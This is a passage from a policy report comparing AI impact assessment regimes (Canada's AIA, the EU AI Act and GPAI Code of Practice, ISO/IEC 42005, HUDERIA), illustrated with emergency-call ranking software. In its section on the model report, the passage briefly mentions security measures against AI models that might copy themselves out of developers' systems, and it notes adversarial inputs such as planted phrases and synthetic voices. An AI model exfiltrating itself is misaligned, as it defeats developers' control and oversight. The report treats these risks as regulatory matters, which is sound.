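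Counting these records would not show how well departments comply, because it is unclear how many systems should have one. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government published an early version of a federal AI Register in late 2025 and had to combine AIAs with parliamentary answers, access-to-information requests and other records to compile it. This suggests that the assessments give an incomplete picture of the government's AI. Part of the reason is that many AI systems make no administrative decisions and need no AIA, but an outsider could not distinguish these from systems whose departments failed to publish a required one.

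The published files are still far more informative than the American inventories. Anyone can see the individual answers, and the records listed above are machine-readable. Researchers could compare every department's response to the same question, which is impossible with the unpublished US assessments.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the questionnaire has changed. One older assessment from Public Services and Procurement Canada has a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37, which qualified for the deduction and gave a current score of 46. The deduction requires 80% of the maximum mitigation score, so that maximum must have been 46 or less. It is now 77, and 37 points would be only 48%. Raw scores have changed too, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier version of the tool had fewer questions, with 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation. A newer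 assessment could therefore have a higher score because the system is riskier or just because the questionnaire is longer.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model used in employment insurance shows how a low score can limit what a department must tell clients. The model scored 30 points, received no deduction and was rated level I. The department recorded that officers would recalculate a client's file if the client made an inquiry. But at level I it did not have to tell clients that it used a model, so some may not have known they had a reason to ask. The level I notice in the 2024 draft would fix this particular problem.

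*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It criticised the assessment for opening with yes/no questions that seemed subjective, such as whether "the stakes of the decision" were very high, with no room to elaborate. The department had described the training data only in general terms and said little about why the tool might go wrong. Although the paper's example was a single assessment, the criticism applies to the form itself, because two honest officials could answer the question about stakes differently without having to explain why.

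Some mitigation answers may describe what a department intends to do. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that the privacy section asked whether users intended to complete a separate privacy assessment. The current instructions tell departments to be ready to supply documents "upon request", so a "yes" can earn points before anyone has seen the evidence. If a Canadian department had checked its data but, like the IRS, had not documented the checks, it could still answer the data quality questions truthfully and earn the points.

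The files can also be vague about who is accountable. The pay-backlog assessment lists a unit, Human Capital Management – Data Modernization, as its respondent rather than a person. The current questionnaire records the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, so an auditor has a specific person to contact.

### The reasons for a fixed form and the changes since 2025

The government uses the questionnaire to sort systems by impact, so that the requirements for each system are proportionate to its impact. The Secretariat says it developed the questions openly with public institutions, academics and civil society, and lets anyone reuse them under an open licence. The results page shows why a system got its level. Departments that give the same answers get the same level. American agencies cannot achieve this consistency while each decides for itself what "principal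 basis" means.

A fixed form is weaker at detecting differences between settings. The city and rural control rooms, for example, would probably have received nearly the same score because they used the same software. More questions could capture more of these differences, but officials in Ottawa would have to anticipate every setting.

The Secretariat has kept revising the form. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reported that the team in charge considered it a work in progress. In June 2025 the government added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more space to explain impacts and mitigations, which partly addresses the complaint about yes/no questions. The other amendments aimed to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring. The added explanations do not affect the score, even if a department describes exactly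 how a second medical examination protects passengers.

The government also published a guide to peer review in January 2025 to make reviews more consistent and robust. Under the 2023 directive, experts reviewed the system. The 2024 draft had them also review the AIA and its supporting documents, so they could challenge a doubtful answer about the stakes of a decision. But level I systems need no peer review, so if a department underestimates the risks enough to score its system at level I, the experts most likely to notice the mistake won't review it.

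## The European Union's risk file, rights assessment and model report

In Washington and Ottawa, the department that wants to use an AI system writes the assessment. European law divides the work among as many as three organisations, each writing about the part it controls. Suppose the city and rural control rooms are in France, and the emergency-call software they buy runs on a language model from another company. The EU's AI Act, with a code that supplements it, provides for three documents:

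| | Risk management file | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Safety and Security Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The software company (the provider) | Each control room (the deployer) | The developer of the language model |
| Basis | Articles 9 and 15, Annex IV | Article 27 | Article 55 and a voluntary Code of Practice |
| Subject | Risks to health, safety and rights from the software | Effects of one control room's use on the people concerned | Large-scale dangers from the model, in any use |
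| Official reader | National authorities, on request | A national authority | The EU's AI Office |

This division roughly matches CISA's three categories of risk. Article 9 deals mainly with failures, Article 15 with attacks on the AI system, and the model report with attacks that use AI.

### Which systems are high-risk

Articles 9 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and ranking emergency calls. The second is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved machinery out of the second group. The European Commission must now write matching AI requirements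 into the separate machinery rules.

A provider can conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion before selling the system, give the documentation to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The provider makes this decision without knowing how heavily each customer's staff will rely on the output, whereas in the United States the agency using the system makes the comparable decision.

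The July amendments also removed the provider's short summary of its reasons from the database entry. Outsiders will be able to see which exemption a provider relied on, but not why it thought the exemption applied. The American rule is stricter on this point because agencies must publish a summary of their justification.

### The provider's risk management process

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, in four steps:

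1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that show up in monitoring data after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures targeted at the risks.

For the emergency software, the provider would identify in the first step the case of the collapsed husband whose snoring makes him seem asleep. In the second, it would add the case of a dispatcher who stops reading the transcripts and sends ambulances in the order shown on screen. The provider has to consider likelihood because the Act's definition of risk includes probability, but Article 9 contains no scale for it.

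The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This limit is sensible for a software company, but it leaves out much of what made the rural control room dangerous. The provider can improve the software's handling of rural accents and warn that a wrong ranking matters more where ambulances are scarce, but it can't give the district a third ambulance.

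The provider must try mitigations in a fixed order. It first eliminates or reduces each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls, where appropriate, for the risks that remain, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. In this case, the company would first retrain the model on rural calls and poor phone lines. It might then add a control that sends any call with bad audio straight to a dispatcher, and finally explain in the instructions how much the error rate rises on a bad line. It could not skip the retraining just because a warning in the instructions is cheaper. OMB and the Canadian government set no such order, so a department following their rules could choose staff training over a better model.

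The provider must also consider how the Act's requirements interact. That should bring up the conflict between safety and security in the "collapsed" rule.

### When residual risk is acceptable

The measures must reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable", but it requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds before testing the system against them.

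The software company still has a lot of freedom in how it sets the limit. Suppose it decides that the software may rank no more than 2% of cardiac arrests too low. In the earlier example, the city had 7 such errors among 700 arrests and the rural district had 0.6 among 20. Combined, that is 7.6 errors in 720 arrests, or about 1.1%, so the software passes. If the company applies the same limit to each district separately, the software fails in the rural one, where the rate is 3%. Both tests use a threshold set in advance, but only the second would force the company to deal with the rural calls before selling the software there.

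A draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is meant to make this process more precise. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, and would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Separate clauses cover setting the criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, checking that mitigations work, and evaluating the remaining risk. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, where an error rate may not be the right measure.

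No single level of acceptable risk could suit a hiring tool, a lift and an ambulance queue, which is a good reason to let providers set their own. The international standard for medical devices, from which the draft borrows some of its vocabulary, also sets no acceptable level. But an outside body checks the makers of most higher-risk medical devices, whereas AI providers certify their own compliance for every use in Annex III except some biometric systems. These providers would therefore set the limit, run the test, judge the result and sign the declaration, and a national authority might look at the file only after something had gone wrong.

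### The technical file and the cybersecurity duty

The provider records the results in a technical file, which it keeps for ten years. Annex IV lists what the file must contain. These are the entries that bear most directly on risk, with what the software company might write:

| Entry in Annex IV | Emergency-call software |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | A cardiac arrest ranked low because the caller mentions snoring |
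| Risk management system | The 2% limit, the reasons for it, the measures chosen and the residual risk |
| Validation and testing | Error rates by district, with test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed |
| Human oversight | How dispatchers see the reasons for a score and overrule it |
| Cybersecurity measures | Tests with synthetic voices and planted phrases |
| Monitoring after sale | How control rooms report missed arrests, and who reviews the reports |
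| Standards applied | The European risk standard, or a description of what the company did instead |

The signed test reports would have prevented the IRS's problem of undocumented checks. The entry on risk management is weaker because it calls for a detailed description of the risk management "system". A provider could interpret that as a description of its procedures, without a record of the measure taken and the remaining risk for each hazard. The draft standard has a clause on a *risk management file*, which it defines as the records and other documents that risk management produces. That clause will probably determine whether authorities can trace a particular hazard from start to finish.

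Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures against corrupted training data, tampered model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Someone who learns which phrases push a call to the top of the queue is using an input designed to cause a mistake, so the provider must address it. It is less clear whether the provider must address thirty fake heart attack calls, because it could argue that anyone can flood a telephone line and that its software has no particular vulnerability. Even so, attacks on the AI belong in the same file as its malfunctions, which the American system does not guarantee.

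Under the July amendments, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The European Parliament and Council explain that this applies only to the extent that the product's declaration under that law covers those requirements. A declaration about software updates and access control would not show whether a cloned voice can fool the ranking. A draft standard, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, went out for comment in May 2026.

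### The deployer's rights assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It has six parts:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information
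- how the deployer will carry out human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain

The assessment is the natural place to record local facts missing from the provider's file. The rural control room could explain that it has two ambulances and that many callers have an accent the software handles badly. A late ambulance also concerns the right to life, which assessors might overlook if they associate fundamental rights mainly with privacy and discrimination.

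But the six parts include no rating of likelihood or severity, no residual risk and no signature accepting it. The last part covers the response to harm, and human oversight is the only preventive measure on the list. A cardiac patient who waits 25 minutes too long may die, and a complaints procedure can't prevent that. Yet the control room could comply by describing its complaints procedure in detail without considering whether to send calls with bad audio straight to a dispatcher.

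The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Both control rooms would have to write an assessment. A private company that uses AI to reject job applicants would not, even though its software is high-risk. A public hospital whose AI reads scans would not have to either if that AI is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since Article 27 covers only the uses listed in Annex III.

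The European Commission's *Article 27* also excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider of software that controls a water company's valves must still follow Article 9, and the water company must follow the instructions and monitor the system. But the Act does not require anyone to record how a failure would affect that particular town, including whether the hospital has a reserve tank or whether staff could still close the valve by hand.

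One reason for the exclusion may be that a rights assessment suits decisions about individuals better than the control of valves. Infrastructure operators also have duties under separate EU laws on resilience and network security. Those laws could fill the gap if operators treat an AI's own mistakes as a hazard, along with storms and hackers. Still, the exclusion is odd compared with the American assessments of 2024, which dealt only with infrastructure.

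After finishing the assessment, the deployer notifies the national market surveillance authority and submits a completed template, according to *Article 27* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Public authorities also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database, although some entries on policing and migration are not public. Citizens should therefore learn more from the database than from an American inventory.

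A deployer may rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including one by the provider, according to Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*. This could save small councils much repetitive work, but it could also lead the rural control room to copy the city's assessment and overlook its own longer waits.

### The unfinished template

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most advanced models, must produce the template as a questionnaire. It has not finished, but *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents a draft for comment. The July amendments require the template to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner" and to let them refer to or copy from a data protection assessment they have already written. It is unclear whether the final version will have a scale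 for rating risks.

Other organisations have published methods in the meantime. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, proposed the main elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). He later wrote an advice note for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), which the Commission published with a notice that it is not official guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without using numerical scores or averaging across rights.

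Rating each right separately avoids the main weakness of Canada's single mitigation score, because strong protection of callers' privacy would not change the rating for the right to life. The disadvantage is that an official reviewing ten systems has no total score by which to rank them.

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, has five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities. Deployers could also borrow from the international standard ISO/IEC 42005 or the Council of Europe's method. Two control rooms could therefore both prepare carefully for Article 27 and still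 produce ratings that can't be compared.

### The model report

The language model underneath the emergency software has its own rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to those models' most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is the work of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

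A signatory must consider four risks for every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", so two developers may use the same word for quite different levels of risk.

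The test for acceptable risk is more specific than the one in Article 9. For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers, based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then applies a safety margin. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into the control systems of simulated power stations, and sets its dangerous tier at 10 successes in 20 attempts. If the model succeeds 8 times, it is below the tier. But the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, and attackers will have more time than the testers had. With a margin of three, the developer would treat 7 successes as the limit, so the model could not go on sale without further mitigation. (These figures are invented, because the Code leaves the tiers and the margin to each developer.)

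The developer sends the resulting Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, provided that the developer submits an interim one first. The main contents are:

- *Justification for release:* why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin the developer used, who influenced the decision, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
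- *Risks and evidence:* the risk estimates, the results of the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
- *Safety mitigations:* each measure, such as filtering outputs or training the model to refuse requests, with its limitations.
- *Security measures:* the attackers the developer intends to keep out, and how it protects the model from theft.
- *Outside reports:* any available findings from independent evaluators and security reviewers.

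The conditions that would undo the justification are probably the most useful entry. A developer might write that its justification depends on the model having no access to network-scanning tools. If the developer later adds such a tool, it has to update the report before releasing the change. OMB doesn't require agencies to name in advance the changes that would require a reassessment.

The developer must also compare the systemic risk when mitigations are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. This gives the AI Office some idea of how much the mitigations reduce the risk, which Canada's fixed 15% deduction cannot do.

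The security measures must protect the model against insiders and outside criminals, among others. The Code describes the criminals as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the developer's systems. A developer is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable model. The exemption is logical because a thief would gain little, but the security duty therefore weakens as freely available models improve.

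The Code also separates the people who have a stake in a model from those who check it. At a large developer, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not be responsible for research or product development. A head of research or product can own the risk, while a board committee oversees the process and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns these roles into a checklist, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. Under OMB's memo, by contrast, the manager who wants the software could also accept its risk.

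The public will see less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove commercial secrets. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand information, evaluate models, order mitigations, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

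Three American states regulate some of the same developers, with more emphasis on public documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and generally gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act starts on January 1, 2027, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The rules overlap enough that the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*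 (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on the California law.

### Dates and the late standard

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. A few days before that date, the July amendments postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties |
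| December 2, 2027 | Articles 9, 15 and 27 for the uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Articles 9 and 15 for AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems that are on the market before their starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council specify that selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell its first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without an Article 9 process. The exemption also gives the company a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the system safer.

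Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Trade Union Confederation reported in *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that the committee had finished its draft of the risk management standard in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. Public comment began in May 2026. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until July 9, and its German counterpart, DIN, ran its enquiry from September 11 to November 11 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

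To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that fast-tracked AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. If the risk standard skips the vote, a good objection to its clause on acceptable risk might not affect the first edition, which providers will use to prepare for December 2027.

The quality management standard is further along. Voting on it closed in June 2026, but iTeh's standards catalogue still listed it as not harmonised. The standard covers the provider's organisation and procedures, so it would not specify how to rate a missed cardiac arrest.

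### What a deployer can get from the provider

A control room can't write a good rights assessment without knowing how often the software fails. Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, and the oversight measures dispatchers need. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data.

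This is more than American agencies can count on under OMB's memo. But the deployer has no general right to see the technical file. If the instructions give an accuracy of 98.9% for all cardiac arrests, the rural control room cannot tell from that figure that its own error rate is nearly three times the average. It could run a trial with its own recorded calls, or insist on seeing results by district before signing the contract. A large city has the bargaining power to insist, but a district with two call-takers may have to accept the standard terms.

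The July amendments strengthened the right to information in other relationships. The software company must have a written agreement with its suppliers, including the language model's developer, that gives it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt from this rule unless they are general-purpose models.

The amendments also help a company that becomes a provider by turning someone else's system into a high-risk one. Unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use, it must give the company sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. A control room that adapts a general call-sorting tool for emergencies could therefore have a stronger claim to the list of failure modes than one that buys finished emergency software. But adapting the tool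 would also give the control room all the duties of Article 9, which few control rooms could manage.

A simple improvement would be for providers to give every deployer that must write a rights assessment the same list of known limitations and failure modes. This should take little extra work, since providers already have to identify these for their own files. They could send sensitive entries in confidence to address the reasonable objection that a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers.

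### The burden on companies and the gaps in protection

The amending regulation contains many of the arguments for reducing the burden on companies. In it, the European Parliament and Council accept that late standards and slow national preparations made that burden "heavier than expected". A provider that designs its own risk process now may have to redo the work when the standard arrives. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products already manage risk under sector laws, and adding a second process for the same product could produce two inconsistent files.

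The amendments respond to several of these points. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, will be able to use a simplified form for the technical file. The Commission must publish guidelines by August 2027 on combining the AI process with existing ones, and it can limit duties under the Act where a sector law gives equivalent protection. These changes are sensible if the combined file still covers the AI's own failures. The case for delaying the rights assessment is weaker, because a deployer can describe who calls an ambulance, and how long they wait, without a technical standard. But the deployer also needs the provider's instructions, and the duty to supply them takes effect on the same new date.

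Rights organisations are more concerned that the assessments will not be thorough enough. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) called for meaningful public consultation on the template and guidance on how to carry out an assessment. The Commission's request for feedback partly meets the call for consultation. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2025) warns that AI can profoundly affect rights when authorities use it to decide who receives benefits or asylum. Uuk reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement of the Act.

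Enforcement is a particular weakness of Article 27. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of a list of duties. The July amendments added the duties to share information with other providers, but the rights assessment is still not on the list. For most deployers, the penalty for skipping the assessment will therefore depend on national law, and each country can decide how far to fine its own public bodies. Control rooms that use the same software and skip the assessment might risk a fine in one country but only a warning in another.

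## Two international templates: ISO/IEC 42005 and HUDERIA

While the Commission finishes its questionnaire, a control room can choose between two methods designed for any country or sector. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both are voluntary guidance and leave users to choose their own rating scales.

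### Setting up the ISO process

An organisation that follows ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) designs one process and uses it for all its AI systems.

It begins by deciding what each assessment will cover, which can be a whole system or one component. In the final draft, from January 2025, ISO warned that changing one component can alter the effects of the whole system. The emergency-call software, for example, might use one model to transcribe calls and another to rank them. A new transcription model that mishears "chest pain" on bad lines would cause wrong rankings even if nobody had changed the ranking model.

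The organisation also decides when to carry out assessments. ISO's draft lists many changes that should lead the organisation to consider a new assessment, including changes to the system's users, data, performance, surroundings and legal requirements. The organisation should reassess before making the change. OMB asks for retesting after a significant modification, when callers may already depend on the new version.

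An organisation can limit full assessments to high-risk systems if it documents what "high-risk" means, and it can use a shorter assessment to identify them. Even a short assessment would improve on the American rule, which lets an agency exempt a listed use without assessing its risks. The organisation also sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses (those that could seriously harm people or society) and its own scales for rating impacts. One ambulance service could therefore give any possible death its highest rating, while another reserves that rating for accidents that kill ten people.

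Someone has to define the scope, find the staff and money, and contact people who can contribute, including security staff and labour representatives. At the control room, the dispatchers' union might report that staff stop reading the transcripts on night shifts. According to the law firm CMS's guide to the ISO standard, the approval procedure should specify who signs and when the organisation needs outside validation. The organisation chooses the signatory, who could be the manager who wants the software, as under OMB's memo. After approval, staff monitor the system and review the assessment periodically.

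### The ISO assessment record

The second main part of the standard covers what to record about each system. The table shows the headings, with entries the rural control room might make.

| Part of the record | Rural control room |
|---|---|
| Scope | Ranking of medical calls, including the transcription model |
| System | Intended use: ordering the queue. Unintended use: judging dispatchers' performance |
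| Data and its quality | The provider trained the model mostly on city calls |
| Algorithms and models | Which language model the provider used, and how it adapted and tested it |
| Deployment environment | Local accent, poor phone lines, two ambulances |
| Interested parties | Directly affected: callers, patients and dispatchers. Others: the nearest hospital |
| Benefits and harms | Faster dispatch for most urgent calls; an extra 25 minutes for a cardiac patient ranked too low |
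| Failures and misuse | The software crashes; dispatchers send ambulances without reading the transcript |
| Measures | Calls with bad audio go straight to a dispatcher |

The part on the deployment environment has one heading for geographical area and languages and another for complexity and constraints. An assessor who fills in both is unlikely to overlook the accent or the shortage of ambulances.

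CMS adds that the assessment should evaluate the magnitude and likelihood of each impact, neither of which OMB's list requires. An annex helps assessors look for harms and benefits under headings such as fairness, reliability, security, privacy and the environment.

Another annex contains an example template, which in ISO's draft ended with failures and misuse and had no separate heading for measures. A control room that filled in only the template could describe the missed cardiac arrest in detail without recording any measures to address it.

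*Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes its own audit method for AI projects, describes the standard as guidance on which topics to include. That is fair, because the standard leaves most of the measurement to the user. Each organisation has to decide how to combine magnitude and likelihood into a rating, and how high a rating should stop a system from going live. The standard costs 181 Swiss francs, so a patient's family would have to buy it to check whether the control room had followed it.

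### The management standard, ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage all its AI. Impact assessment is one of the standard's controls. ISO/IEC 42005 gives detailed guidance on these assessments, and an annex explains how to fit that guidance into the management system.

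*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that outside auditors can certify an organisation against 42001 but not against 42005. A buyer could easily overestimate what a certificate shows. The provider of the emergency software could have excellent procedures, pass its audit, and still sell a product that ranks 3% of rural cardiac arrests too low. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) similarly notes that 42001 is not a technical specification for individual systems and that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

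*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply chain company, applied the management standard while introducing an AI assistant for its staff. The company compared the new requirements with those of the information security standard it already followed, and reused its existing processes for data management and cybersecurity. It also set up a method for periodically rating AI risks by likelihood and impact. Reusing a security process probably helps the AI and security teams stay in contact.

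### The four elements of HUDERIA

HUDERIA began as a more prescriptive method. A Council of Europe committee asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for a proposal. The proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), included a long template with specific questions, such as whether people might mistake the system for a human. It also had an index that combined the ratings into one number. The adopted method has neither the long template nor the index.

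The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements, which users may reorder or use only in part.

*Context-based risk analysis* (COBRA) starts with the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect. The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions, such as poor phone lines, that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. It lists the possible impacts, gives each an initial rating and decides how much further work the system needs. If the impacts are insignificant or unlikely, the assessment can end there.

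At this stage the team also considers "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all. For the rural control room, one such question is whether spending the software money on another dispatcher would save more lives. The team should look especially closely at any risk that AI adds to the existing situation, which here is the difference between the software's error rate and the dispatchers'.

In *stakeholder engagement*, the team gets information from people the system may affect. The team identifies these people, considers its own blind spots, sets objectives, and chooses and uses a method such as interviews or public meetings.

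In the *risk and impact assessment*, the team works out how each harm could happen and rates it again in more detail, using what it learned from the people it consulted.

The *mitigation plan* lists the available responses from most to least preferred: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. The control room could avoid some missed arrests by not using the software on calls with bad audio, and mitigate others with the "collapsed" rule. Restoring might mean rehabilitation for a patient who survives with an injury, and compensating might mean a payment to the family of one who dies. The Council of Europe prefers the first two, which matters especially for ambulance calls because the other two cannot help a patient who has died.

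The result is a table with four columns for the area of concern, the risk, the result of the assessment and the mitigation. Each completed row links a mitigation to a risk, which many of the American sector assessments failed to do. But the table has no column for residual risk, and the method has no step in which a named official accepts it. The plan should state who is responsible for mitigation and monitoring, and the team reviews the whole assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

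### Rating severity and probability

HUDERIA divides severity into three variables and rates probability separately:

- *Scale* is how serious the harm would be. A missed cardiac arrest could mean death or brain damage.
- *Scope* is how many people the harm affects and for how long. The team also considers whether some groups are more exposed, such as callers with the local accent.
- *Reversibility* is how far people can return to their earlier situation. For a missed cardiac arrest, the answer is often not at all.
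- *Probability* is how likely the harm is, based on data, expert judgement or both.

Separating reversibility from scale is useful because two harms can be equally serious at first but differ in whether anyone can repair them. A wrongly stopped benefit payment and a wrongly demolished house could both leave a family homeless, but an official can restart the payment the next day.

Scope and probability are harder to keep apart when an error happens repeatedly. The rural software ranks 3% of about 20 cardiac arrests too low each year, or about 0.6 patients. One team could record 20 people under scope and 3% under probability. Another could record 0.6 people under scope and call the probability high because an error is almost certain within a few years. HUDERIA doesn't specify the period over which to estimate probability, so both entries are defensible.

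The Council of Europe suggests that users consider a method for combining the variables, which could be a formula, a matrix or a set of rules. Suppose a team rates two of the rural control room's risks from 1 to 4 on each variable, with 4 the worst, and adds up the results:

| Risk | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cardiac arrest waits too long | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
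| People with broken bones wait longer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

This team would deal with the broken bones first. A second team could accept all eight ratings but give priority to any harm likely to kill someone, so it would start with the cardiac arrests. Both would be following HUDERIA, in which the Council of Europe says a method may take into account grave harms to a few people and minor harms to many, but does not rank them.

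Adding the numbers also gives severity three quarters of the possible points, because three of the four variables measure it. Mantelero criticised the Turing Institute's earlier index for adding severity and likelihood, and warned against "unjustified overweighting". On two four-point scales, addition gives the same total to a terrible harm that almost never happens (4 + 1) and a moderate harm that happens fairly often (2 + 3). Multiplying gives 4 and 6, which ranks the moderate harm as the worse risk. Neither formula is correct in general, because the numbers are only labels for levels.

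The Council of Europe avoided this criticism by leaving out the index, but users who need a ranking still have to invent one. Mantelero's own method has four fixed levels, so two users at least start with the same scale. He also doubted that anyone could define a benchmark for the level of democracy or quantify an AI system's effect on it, and that problem remains in the adopted version. A team that can count late ambulances would still struggle to measure how much a news recommendation system damages an election.

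### Safety and security in the two methods

After the methodology, the Council of Europe published a detailed model for the first element, the COBRA resources. They include 34 questions about risk factors, 17 areas of possible concern and a list of sectors. The questions about how many people are affected come with examples, ranging from a local charity with 60 employees to an identity system for more than 50 million people. These examples are the closest the model comes to a shared scale.

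HUDERIA treats physical safety as a matter of human rights. Its first area of concern is physical and mental integrity, which includes the right to life, so a flood caused by dam software belongs in the assessment. One question covers outages when AI replaces critical infrastructure. Another combines malfunction, misuse and malicious use, which is a lot to cover in one answer.

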